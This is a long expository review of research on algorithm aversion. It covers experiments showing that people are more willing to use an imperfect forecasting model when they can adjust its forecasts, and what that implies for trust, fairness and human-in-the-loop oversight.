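# Trust in algorithms that people may modify: the evidence, and what it means for fairness and human oversight

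## Why people reject forecasting models that outperform them

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a person's forecast to a more accurate one from an algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. "Algorithm" here means any fixed, evidence-based procedure that turns data about a case into a forecast or recommendation. It can be a computer program or a formula worked out on paper, and researchers often call it a model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and tested it in five experiments.

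This tendency matters to anyone who has a good model and needs other people to use it. A university may have a formula that forecasts applicants' success better than its admissions officers do, but gain nothing because the officers ignore it. Letting the officers change the formula's forecasts might persuade them to use it, but might also make the forecasts less accurate. Allowing changes is worthwhile only if the benefit of wider use outweighs any loss of accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; in print 2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

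### What a forecasting model does

One task in the 2018 paper was to predict how a high school senior had done on a standardized math test. The answer is a percentile: a student at the 70th percentile scored higher than about 70% of those who took the test. The forecaster sees nine facts about the student and writes down a number. The model uses the same nine facts and nothing else. To build such a model, analysts take the records of many students whose results they already know (thousands, in this case) and look for the rule that would have come closest to those results. In the simplest kind, a linear model, the rule is a weighted sum:

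forecast = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is one of the facts, written as a number. Each w is the weight the analysts' calculation gives that fact, and b is a constant. Once the weights are fixed, the same facts always produce the same forecast.

The forecasts are still often wrong. The model for the math test missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and the experimenters told participants so. This figure is the average absolute error, the mean distance between forecast and truth, whether the forecast was too high or too low. If a model puts two students at 60 and they turn out to be at 80 and 45, it has missed by 20 and 15, an average of 17.5. Someone who wrote "50" for every student would miss by about 25 on average, provided the students were spread evenly over the scale. Nine facts about a teenager help predict a test score, but they leave a good deal about the score that no forecaster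 can predict from them.

A model can be inaccurate and still predict better than a person. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book reviewing about 20 studies that compared formulas with human judgment. The formula did at least as well in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). (Meehl had originally credited one study to the humans, but its statistics were inflated.) In an early comparison, from 1943, college counselors predicted freshmen's grades with access to each student's aptitude score, high school record, further test results, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and high school record was about as accurate as the counselors for women and more accurate for men.

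One explanation, from Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), is that people are good at picking out which facts matter but bad at combining them. Few people have any basis for deciding how much a slightly better grade average should count against a lower test score, while a formula at least applies the same weights each time. Dawes compared predictions of how professors would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the professors' (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), though this figure rests on only 23 students. A fitted model reached .38, and a cruder formula that gave three facts equal weight reached .48.

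*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the largest of these reviews. It found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of human health and behavior. According to Grove and Meehl's summary of the review, the formula was more accurate in 64 of the 136 studies, roughly even with the human in 64, and less accurate in 8. Because almost half the studies showed no clear difference, the common claim that models beat people is a little too strong. But the people in most of these studies had more information than the formula did, and a formula is usually cheaper to run, so Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count in the formula's favor.

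Professionals have been slow to adopt forecasting algorithms, despite the algorithms' record of outperforming people. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey by Vrieze and Grove in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make predictions.

### What happens after people see the model err

The 2015 experiments tested when people reject a model that forecasts better than they do. In Study 1, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They saw eight facts about each real past applicant, including test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast how well the applicant had done relative to classmates. The experimenters told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts from the same data.

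Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, which differed in the practice they got before the paid task. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true answers. A third made its own forecasts and saw them beside the model's forecasts and the true answers. The control group had no practice. The paid task consisted of ten forecasts, with a bonus of $1 for each one within 5 percentiles of the true answer. Before starting it, each participant had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine the bonus for all ten rounds.

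In the paid round, the model was more accurate than the participants, missing by 22.1 percentiles on average compared with their 26.6. The participants did slightly worse than they would have by answering "50" every time for an evenly spread group. They would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, ranking US states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers, with participants recruited online and a single paid forecast. Here the model's lead was much larger. In Study 3b, which had 1,036 participants, it missed by 4.3 ranks and the people by 8.3. Two later reworkings of the public data, *An example data analysis* for Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b, give the number in each group who chose the model:

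| What the group saw before choosing | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts and the truth | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts and the truth | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both sets of forecasts and the truth | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Most people who had never seen the model perform chose to use it when they could refuse. Among those who had seen it perform, the share who chose it was about 40 percentage points lower in Study 1 and 15 points lower in Study 3b. Seeing the errors in their own forecasts had almost no effect on whether people chose the model.

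The bottom row is the most informative because the people in it could compare the model with the human forecaster. Someone who has watched only the model has learned that it makes mistakes but nothing new about their own skill, so some loss of faith is reasonable. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who could compare had watched the model outperform the human, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. That difference is clear in three of the four experiments that allow the test. In Study 3a it was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = .111).

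The effect also held in the remaining two studies. Study 2 showed all 206 participants both sets of forecasts and varied the pay rule. People were reluctant to use the model under every rule, most of all when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the dollar, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in themselves. In Study 4 the alternative to the model was an earlier participant's forecasts, so nobody was defending their own. Seeing the model err still made people less willing to use it, though they seemed more willing overall to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own.

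People reject more accurate forecasting models partly because they lose confidence in them after seeing them make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost less confidence in human forecasters, even when the humans made larger mistakes. On a five-point scale in Study 1, confidence in the model averaged a little over 3 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.5 among those who had. Confidence in the human forecasts barely changed, and seeing their errors reliably lowered it in only one of four experiments. Confidence does not fully explain the choice, though, because most people who were equally confident in both forecasters still chose the human.

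Some of the loss of confidence in the model was justified, because people had expected far too much of it. Control participants in Study 3b expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. The mistake was switching to human forecasts, which had about twice the error.

An older theory holds that people reject models because they want perfection and believe only a human can reach it. The 2015 data count against this, since participants in every group of Study 3b rated the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, offers a related explanation. Human forecasts vary more in quality than a model's, and people may accept a higher chance of very bad forecasts in return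 for a higher chance of very good ones.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years later a group of experiments seemed to show the reverse. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only the label on it. In the first experiment 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. Half read that the figure came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured weight on advice:

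weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it entirely scores 1. The average was .45 when the advice was said to come from an algorithm and .30 when it was said to come from a person. At those averages, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the human one. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average predicted the opposite preference. Logg and colleagues used the term "algorithm appreciation" for giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. People did not simply defer to the algorithm, since in the weight experiment they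 still relied more on their own first guess than on nearly perfect advice.

The two bodies of work conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in the 2019 experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model make mistakes also tended to prefer it. The experiments also offered different alternatives. People choosing between two advisers decide which outsider to trust, whereas people choosing between a model and themselves are influenced by their high opinion of their own judgment. Logg and colleagues tested the two choices separately, using the airline task from Study 3a without the practice stage. Of the participants choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and their own forecast. Both groups had nearly the same confidence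 in the algorithm, but people rated their own forecasts above a stranger's, so the difference seems to come from self-regard.

Expertise also reduced reliance on the algorithm. In a further experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had received the algorithm's advice.

Reviews of the wider literature also find that people's responses to AI depend on the setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers' responses to AI and found a mild average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Another review of 163 studies, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. People readily accept AI for detecting fraud but resist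 it for therapy or job interviews.

### Control over the model, and two kinds of fairness

The 2015 participants had to use the algorithm's answers entirely or not at all, while those giving weight to advice could move partway toward its answer. A manager can offer staff that middle course by giving them outcome control, the power to change the model's answer in a given case. If the model gives a student a 62, a counselor who knows that the student was ill last term can change it to 70. Process control is the power to influence how the model is built, for instance by choosing which facts it uses or how it is trained. *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, a later paper with the same main title as the 2018 one, compares the two.

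Some arithmetic shows what outcome control has to achieve. Call the average error of people working alone H, the model's error M, the error that people's changes add to the model's forecasts c, and uptake u. If those who accept the model are otherwise as good at forecasting as those who refuse it, the average error over everyone is

H − u(H − M − c)

In Study 1 the model's advantage, H − M, was about 4.5 percentiles. With uptake at 23%, as in the group that saw both sets of forecasts, the model would improve the overall average by only about 1 percentile. If letting people change the model's forecasts doubled uptake, the organization would benefit as long as the changes removed less than half of the model's advantage. If the changes improved the forecasts, c would be negative and the gain would be larger, but Dietvorst and colleagues note that in earlier forecasting research such changes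 often made forecasts worse.

Outside the laboratory, outcome control usually takes the form of a human in the loop, a person who can review and change an algorithm's answer before it takes effect. An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Reviewers can err by overriding a sound recommendation or through automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation when it is wrong. The same reviewer may make both errors. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of whether reviewers help, because that depends on whether they override the recommendations that were wrong.

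Average accuracy also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Suppose a school uses forecasts to place students in remedial classes, and wrongly places 20% of the capable students from one neighborhood and 5% of those from another. This is an error-rate disparity, a difference between groups in how often people are wrongly flagged or wrongly cleared. Measuring it requires knowing how the students would have done in regular classes. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision is made, such as whether the school judged everyone on relevant facts or whether students could make their case to someone who could change the result. Giving every student a hearing might not narrow the gap between the neighborhoods, and the school could close that gap by recalibrating the model without giving any student a say.

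## The experiments: who chose the model when they could adjust it

The 2015 experiments offered people a model they could only accept or refuse. In the 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues gave one group the same choice and let other groups change the model's forecasts to varying degrees. Everyone knew the model's average error beforehand. Studies 1 and 2 compared how many people in each group chose to use the model and how accurate their forecasts were.

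### The task, the warning and the pay

Study 1 took about 20 minutes of an hour-long laboratory session at the University of Pennsylvania, which paid participants $10. Participants were told that they would forecast the math results of 20 real students, and they read a description of the nine facts in each student's profile. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), which reused the task in Switzerland, lists those facts. The profile gives the student's race, region, favorite subject, desired occupation at age 30 and highest expected degree. It also gives the family's socioeconomic status in fifths, how many of the student's friends are not going to college, how many times the student has taken the PSAT (a practice version of a college admission test) and whether the student has taken any Advanced Placement test (an exam on college-level material). The profile includes no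 grades or earlier test scores, which helps explain why even a good model makes large errors.

Participants then read about the model, which the instructions called "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts." Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, identify it as a simple linear regression, the kind of weighted sum described above. On the next page, participants read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average and might miss by more or less for the 20 students ahead. They learned about its errors from this single figure, whereas people in 2015 had watched the model miss one case after another.

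The bonus was $5 for an average error within 5 percentiles over all 20 forecasts, and it fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles, so an average error above 25 earned nothing. A participant who relied on the model and got its usual error of 17.5 would earn $2. So would someone who missed ten students by 5 percentiles and the other ten by 30, since the average is the same. Earning $3 would require an average error 2.5 percentiles lower. Someone who wrote "50" every time would end up near the line between $1 and nothing. In the 2015 admissions experiment, each close forecast had earned its own dollar, so large misses didn't reduce the bonus as they did under the 2018 rule.

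Only then did participants learn which of four arrangements applied to them. The experimenters had assigned these at random:

- **Can't-change:** use the model's 20 forecasts as they stand, or use only your own.
- **Adjust-by-10:** use the model and move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or use only your own.
- **Change-10:** use the model and overrule up to 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, or use only your own.
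- **Use-freely:** see the model's forecast for each student and give any answer you like.

Each participant typed out a sentence describing the arrangement, to show that they understood it. People in the first three groups then made one choice that covered all 20 students. In the can't-change group, the first option read "Use only the statistical model's estimated percentiles to determine my bonus." In the adjust-by-10 group, that option ended with "adjusting them up to 10 percentiles if need be." The alternative in all three groups was to base the bonus only on the participant's own estimates. Anyone who chose this made all 20 forecasts without seeing the model's.

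People who can adjust a model's forecasts can also leave them alone, so anyone who would accept a fixed model has no obvious reason to refuse an adjustable one. Uptake should therefore rise at least a little when people can adjust the model. The experiments could show how much it rose, and whether it still rose when people could make only small changes.

### Study 1

The 288 people who finished Study 1 were 22 years old on average, with a little over 70 in each group. In the can't-change group, 32% chose the model, compared with 73% in the change-10 group and 76% in the adjust-by-10 group. With groups this small, the 44-point gap between can't-change and adjust-by-10 could be off by about 15 points in either direction, but even a gap of about 29 points would be a large effect.

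The 32% is low compared with the 2015 admissions experiment, where 65% of people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it. Only about a quarter of those who had seen it make errors did so. The tasks and the pay differed, so the comparison is loose, but one sentence about a model's average error may put people off nearly as much as watching it make errors.

Participants who chose an adjustable model used only part of the freedom they had. In the adjust-by-10 group, they moved the forecasts by 4.71 percentiles on average, less than half of the limit. In the change-10 group, they altered 8.54 forecasts on average, and only 39% used all ten changes, as Dietvorst and colleagues reported in an earlier draft of the paper. Averaged over all 20 students, the change-10 group moved the forecasts by 5.29 percentiles, close to the adjust-by-10 figure. But each participant in the change-10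 group could change the forecasts for at most half of the students, so the individual changes were much larger.

The use-freely group has no uptake figure. Bohlen and colleagues, who followed the same procedure in their own experiment, explain that asking people whether they will use the model is meaningless when they can change its answer to anything. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore looked at how far people's answers were from the model's forecasts. They count a person as using an algorithm to the extent that the person gives its forecast some positive weight, which brings their answer closer to it.

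By that measure the use-freely group used the model a good deal. Their forecasts were 8.18 percentiles from the model's on average. The comparison figure comes from the can't-change group, in which everyone wrote down forecasts without seeing the model's, even those whose bonus depended on the model alone. These forecasts were 18.66 percentiles away. Seeing the model's number thus closed a little over half the distance:

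1 − 8.18 ÷ 18.66 ≈ .56

That resembles a weight on advice of .56, except that it compares two groups of people instead of one person's two guesses.

Nobody in the use-freely group had agreed to rely on the model. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that these participants anchored on it, meaning that their own estimates shifted toward the number they saw first. Anchoring can happen without any decision to trust the source, so this result is weaker evidence of willingness to use the model than the uptake figures are. The group also moved further from the model than people who had chosen it in the adjust-by-10 and change-10 groups. This may be partly because the use-freely group included people who would have refused the model if given the choice.

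At the end, participants rated their confidence in the model's forecasts and in their own, and estimated how far off each had been. Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups on these questions in Study 1 or Study 2.

### A second task, and the trouble with unlimited changes

Study S2, in the paper's supplement, repeated the result with a different task. It is apparently the experiment that the earlier draft described in full. In that experiment, 1,040 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, did the airline task from the 2015 experiments. They saw each state's name, its number of major airports and its rank on population, number of counties, household income and travel spending. The model's forecasts were again off by 4.3 ranks on average, but this time participants knew that in advance. Because ranks run only to 50, the limit on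 each adjustment was 5 ranks instead of 10 percentiles. The model was chosen by 47% of people who could change nothing, 75% of those who could adjust each forecast and 77% of those who could overrule ten of them.

Accuracy improved much less than uptake. The adjust-by-5 group did slightly better than the can't-change group, but the difference could have been chance (p = .097). The change-10 group did no better, even though its uptake was 30 points higher. One reason was that people in that group who used the model changed it a lot. They moved the ten forecasts they could alter by 4.17 ranks on average, almost as much as the model's typical error. The other reason was that people who refused the adjustable model missed by 9.02 ranks, compared with 7.70 for people who refused the fixed model. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that anyone who turned down even an adjustable model was likely to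 be a more careless forecaster.

The use-freely group did clearly better than the can't-change group. Its members could change all 20 forecasts as much as they liked, but their forecasts differed from the model's by only 2.64 ranks on average, compared with 7.91 for people who had not seen the model's forecasts.

In another supplementary experiment, Study S3, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how many forecasts people could overrule. Again, the number had no detectable effect on how many people chose the model. More people used the model in the change-10 group than in the can't-change group, but the change-10 group also made large changes and forecast no better. Limiting the size of each change therefore looked safer than limiting the number of changes, and Dietvorst and colleagues then tested how tight the size limit could be.

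### Study 2

Study 2 again used the students' math scores, with 816 people on Mechanical Turk. They were 34 on average, older than the laboratory group. They earned $1 plus a bonus of 50 cents for an average error within 5 percentiles, with 10 cents less for each further 5 percentiles. These bonuses were a tenth of those in the laboratory, and the model's usual error would earn 20 cents. Dietvorst and colleagues turned away 107 people who failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions. Another 53 quit after learning which group they were in, but the rate of quitting did not differ significantly between groups, so quitting is unlikely to explain the results.

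One group could not change the model's forecasts, while the others could adjust each one by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. If people wanted as much control as they could get, fewer should have chosen the model as the limit tightened. The table shows the results alongside those of Study 1 and Study S2.

| Experiment | Changes people could make | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
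|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (laboratory) | None | 32% | – |
| | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.29 percentiles |
| | Each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.71 percentiles |
| Study S2 (online, airline task) | None | 47% | – |
| | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts | 77% | about 2.1 ranks |
| | Each by up to 5 ranks | 75% | 1.83 ranks |
| Study 2 (online) | None | 47% | – |
| | Each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 percentiles |
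| | Each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 percentiles |
| | Each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 percentiles |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised uptake by 21 percentage points. Raising the limit to 10 percentiles added another 3, a difference well within chance. The experiment shows that most of the gain came with the first 2 percentiles, but it does not prove that the size of the limit is irrelevant. With about 208 people in each group, it could have missed a true difference of up to roughly 12 points between the tightest and loosest limits. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people may be slightly sensitive to the limit.

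Participants were about equally likely to choose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, even though the larger limits gave them more room to raise their bonus. Moving every forecast by at most 2 percentiles changes the average error by at most 2, so a participant who started with an average error of 17.5 would finish between 15.5 and 19.5 and earn 20 cents either way. Such small adjustments could change the bonus only if the model's average error on those particular students was near one of the thresholds. Perfect adjustments could bring the bonus to 30 cents with a limit of 5, and to 40 cents with a limit of 10.

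Making the model adjustable increased uptake less online than in the laboratory, mainly because more people online accepted the fixed model. In all three experiments, close to 70% or more of participants chose the adjustable model, while between 32% and 47% chose the fixed one. An organization has less to gain from making a model adjustable if its staff already accept a fixed one fairly readily.

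As in Study 1, people used only part of the allowed range. On average, they moved the forecasts by about half of the limit when it was 10 or 5 percentiles, and by two thirds of it when it was 2. This surprised Dietvorst and colleagues, who reasoned that people who wanted to move forecasts by an average of 5 percentiles would go close to the maximum under a tighter limit. But the averages could have a simpler explanation. Someone who moves half of the forecasts by 10 percentiles and leaves the rest alone averages 5. Under a limit of 5, the same person would average 2.5, even if they used the full limit every time they changed a forecast.

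### Why the groups with control forecast better

In Studies 1 and 2, all three groups with some control over the forecasts made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than the can't-change group. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the difference to more people choosing the model, not to their adjustments improving it. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally good at forecasting, but more people in the can't-change group refused the model, and those who refused it were far more likely to make very large errors and earn nothing. In Study 1's use-freely group, where everyone saw the model's forecasts, nobody's average error exceeded 28 percentiles.

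The formula from the previous section shows how much uptake alone could do. Suppose that people miss by 24.5 percentiles on their own, as those who worked alone in Study 3 did, that the model misses by 17.5, and that people's changes leave its accuracy as it was. The average error over everyone would then be:

- at 32% uptake: 24.5 − 0.32 × 7 ≈ 22.3 percentiles
- at 76% uptake: 24.5 − 0.76 × 7 ≈ 19.2 percentiles

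The group's error falls by about 3 percentiles without anyone becoming a better forecaster.

Small changes also do little harm to a model that is already imprecise. Suppose the model predicts that a student is at the 60th percentile and the true percentile is 77.5, an error of 17.5. Adjusting the forecast by 5 reduces the error to 12.5 if the direction is right and increases it to 22.5 if it is wrong. If people choose the right direction only half the time, the average error is still 17.5. With an adjustment of 25, the error is either 7.5 or 42.5, and the average rises to 25. Large changes do more harm because they can overshoot the true value, which small changes seldom do.

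This helps to explain why, in Study 2, the adjust-by-10 group's forecasts were more accurate than the can't-change group's (p = .009) even though they were not reliably closer to the model's (p = .475). Both comparisons average over the whole group, including people who refused the model. More than half of the can't-change group had ignored the model entirely, while most of the adjust-by-10 group had made small changes to its forecasts. Many small departures can add up to the same average distance as fewer large ones but reduce accuracy less.

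The airline experiment showed that wider use of a model does not guarantee better forecasts when people can overrule ten of the model's forecasts. An organization that measured only how many of its staff agreed to use the model would have judged that arrangement the most successful of the three in the experiment.

### How far the results reach

Dietvorst and colleagues list several limitations of their experiments, the first of which concerns the task. Participants had no information about a student that the model did not also have, so they had little basis for a large correction. A forecaster with important information that the model lacks may do better if free to make large changes, and a tight limit on changes could then reduce accuracy.

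The quality of the model may also affect whether people choose it. People accepted models that missed by 17.5 percentiles or 4.3 ranks, but they might refuse a much worse one even if they could adjust it. It would be more worrying if being able to adjust a model led people to accept one that forecasts worse than they do, because their forecasts would then get worse. Studies 1 and 2 cannot show whether this would happen, because nobody in them received such a model.

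The limits also covered a narrow range, from 2 to 10 percentiles. More people might choose the model with a limit of 20 percentiles, or fewer with a limit of 1, which would give them almost no real control.

The participants were mostly young people in a university laboratory and online workers competing for a few cents. They had no professional reputation to protect and didn't have to answer to anyone for a bad forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues write that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which is one reason to expect a different result with professionals.

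Participants also chose before seeing any of the model's forecasts. People who use a model at work can reconsider after each bad forecast, so in Study 3 Dietvorst and colleagues had participants make a round of forecasts, learn how far off their forecasts were, and then choose again.

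## Whether adjusting a model raises trust in it or only its use

A person can agree to use a forecasting model without trusting it. A counselor who thinks a model is often wrong might still choose it over working alone if she can change its forecasts, because she expects to catch its worst mistakes. She might refuse the same model if she couldn't change them, even though her opinion of it would be the same. Someone looking only at uptake figures couldn't tell her from a counselor who has come to think better of the model.

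Researchers who study how people work with AI often distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper about AI systems that explain their answers, argues for measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by what people do, such as how much weight they give to advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. People may also trust a system without using it.

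In the experiments on adjustable models, "trust" could mean any of four things. The first is choosing to use the model, a behavior measured by uptake. The second is confidence, a belief about how well the model forecasts. The third is satisfaction with the procedure, which is how people feel about the way they had to work. They may be satisfied even when the forecasts are bad. The fourth is tolerance of errors, which is how well confidence or satisfaction holds up when people learn of a mistake. Measuring it requires asking the same question before and after they learn of the mistake.

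In Studies 1 and 2, letting people adjust the model greatly increased their use of it but did not detectably change their confidence in it. But participants rated their confidence before learning their results, and nobody had to decide whether to keep using the model afterward.

### Study 3: choosing again after seeing the results

In Study 3, 818 people on Mechanical Turk made two rounds of 10 forecasts about students' math scores, with a bonus of up to 50 cents for each round. Everyone had to use the model in the first round. About half of the participants were in a model-only group and just looked at the model's forecast for each student. A quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and the remaining quarter could change the forecasts freely.

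After the tenth forecast, participants rated on five-point scales how satisfied they were with this procedure and how confident they were that it had performed well. They learned their average error and their earnings only after giving these ratings. For the second round, they chose between the model alone, their own forecasts alone, and a model whose forecasts they could change. Participants who had been able to make changes in the first round were offered the same rule again. Half of the model-only group was offered a model with the 10-percentile limit, and the other half was offered one without a limit.

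People who could change the forecasts were more satisfied with the procedure (p < .001 for both groups). The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. Confidence was only slightly higher, by about 0.11 standard deviations in the adjust-by-10 group (p = .196) and 0.14 in the use-freely group (p = .093), and either difference could be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings, so the limit on changes seems not to have bothered people.

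Some of the gap in satisfaction may come from having something to do rather than from control over the result. The model-only group only looked at ten numbers, and people may prefer almost any active task to that. This group was less satisfied even though its forecasts were at least as accurate as everyone else's.

After learning their results, more than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form. The table combines the two groups that could make changes in the first round. Dietvorst and colleagues report the shares that chose the model alone. The approximate figures are calculated from the numbers of people in their statistical tests.

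| In the first round | Chose the model alone | Chose the model with changes | Chose their own forecasts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could change the forecasts | 30% | about 52% | about 18% |
| Could not change them | 12% | about 73% | about 15% |

Participants in Study 3 used the model far more than people in the 2015 admissions experiment who had seen it err, but everyone in Study 3 could choose an adjustable model, and most did. The feedback was also milder, since participants learned only a single average error for the round and did not see the error for each student.

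Dietvorst and colleagues take the difference between 30% and 12% as a sign that people who had been able to change the model's forecasts thought more highly of the model relative to themselves. They caution in a footnote that the model-only group made no forecasts and so received no feedback about its own performance, which may have contributed to its preference for its own judgment. People who learn that their ten adjusted forecasts missed by 19 percentiles on average have some reason to doubt their adjustments, while people who only watched the model miss by that much can still believe that they would have done better.

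A simpler explanation that also fits the table is that people may have moved away from whatever they had just done. Both the model alone and the model with changes were more popular with people who had not yet used them. Curiosity or disappointment with the first round could produce both differences without changing people's opinion of the model. About the same share of people abandoned the model altogether whether or not they had been able to change its forecasts.

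Ratings at the end of the experiment are more direct evidence of people's opinion of the model. Compared with the model-only group, people who had been able to make changes in the first round had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and rated its average error more favorably relative to their own (p < .001 for both). In an earlier working version of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues report that the model-only group was more confident in its own forecasts than in the model's, while both other groups were more confident in the model's.

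This is the best evidence in the 2018 paper that control improves people's opinion of a model, but the measure is relative, so it also rises when people think less of their own forecasting. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest in the working version that making forecasts may have taught people how hard the task was, and that satisfaction with the procedure may have improved their feelings about the model. Study 3 can't separate these explanations, because the model-only group lacked both control and practice. In Studies 1 and 2, people without control also made their own forecasts, and their confidence did not differ notably from that of people with control. This somewhat favors practice as the explanation, though those participants had not yet learned their results.

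### Whether control made people more forgiving of errors

The working version makes a stronger claim than the published one. Its abstract says that letting people modify an algorithm makes them "more tolerant of errors," among other effects. The published abstract omits that effect and lists the others nearly unchanged, although the experiment is the same (Study 4 in the working version).

The claim came from a second set of ratings. After learning their average error, participants again rated their satisfaction with the first-round procedure and their confidence in it, and Dietvorst and colleagues measured the change. Only the model-only group became significantly less satisfied and less confident. Relative to that group, the adjust-by-10 group's ratings held up better by about 0.4 standard deviations and the use-freely group's by 0.5 to 0.7. These differences are sizable, and the model-only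 group's forecasts had been no worse, so on the face of it, people with some control forgave the same errors more readily.

The published paper reports these results only in its supplement. In a footnote, Dietvorst and colleagues explain that between the ratings, participants received feedback and also learned about two other procedures, which they then rated alongside their own. Someone in the model-only group who had given the procedure a 3 out of 5 might lower the rating to 2 after learning that other people could change the forecasts, regardless of the feedback. Someone in the adjust-by-10 group learned only about using the model alone and working without it, which few people preferred, and so had less reason to lower their rating. Another group that rated all three procedures without learning its error would have shown how much of the drop came from the comparison.

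The wording of the questions had also changed. People first rated the procedure they had just used, but later rated how satisfied they would be with each procedure in the coming round.

This may also not be tolerance of the algorithm's errors because people who had changed the forecasts were partly responsible for them and may have been forgiving themselves. The 2015 participants had been more lenient toward human forecasts than toward the model's. To test tolerance of the model, the experimenters would have needed to ask about it separately from the procedure, before and after feedback. Study 3 shows that most people will keep using an adjustable model after one disappointing result, but it remains unclear whether they mind its errors any less.

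### When correcting a system lowered trust in it

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that control could instead reduce trust. Its 153 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30. The researchers had drawn boxes around the human faces by hand but presented them as the work of a face-detection system. They put a mistake in 18 of the images, either a missed face or a box around something else.

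One group of participants had to fix each mistake by deleting or drawing boxes. The researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections, and a 45-second pause after each round made this believable. The other group only marked each image as correct or incorrect, and understood that their answers would go to the researchers. In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest, regardless of any corrections.

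In Honeycutt and colleagues' study, people who made corrections trusted the system less whether or not it improved (F = 7.61, p < .01), and estimated its accuracy as lower (F = 6.99, p < .01). The researchers had expected trust to rise if the system improved after the corrections and fall if it didn't. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Trust was measured as average agreement with three statements, that the system performs reliably, that its output is as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow, so the measure mostly reflects confidence as the term is used above.

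The researchers think participants remembered the mistakes more easily than the many images that needed no work, because correcting a mistake takes time and effort. Participants may also have found making corrections annoying.

The result does not contradict the 2018 experiments, because the tasks were different. Honeycutt and colleagues required participants to make corrections, and participants could see when the system was wrong, since anyone can tell whether a box contains a face. By contrast, a person who lowers a math forecast from 60 to 55 doesn't know whether the model made a mistake, so adjusting the forecast doesn't show them the model's errors. The study by Honeycutt and colleagues also measured participants' attitudes without asking whether they wanted to use the system, so they might still have preferred a system they could correct to one they couldn't.

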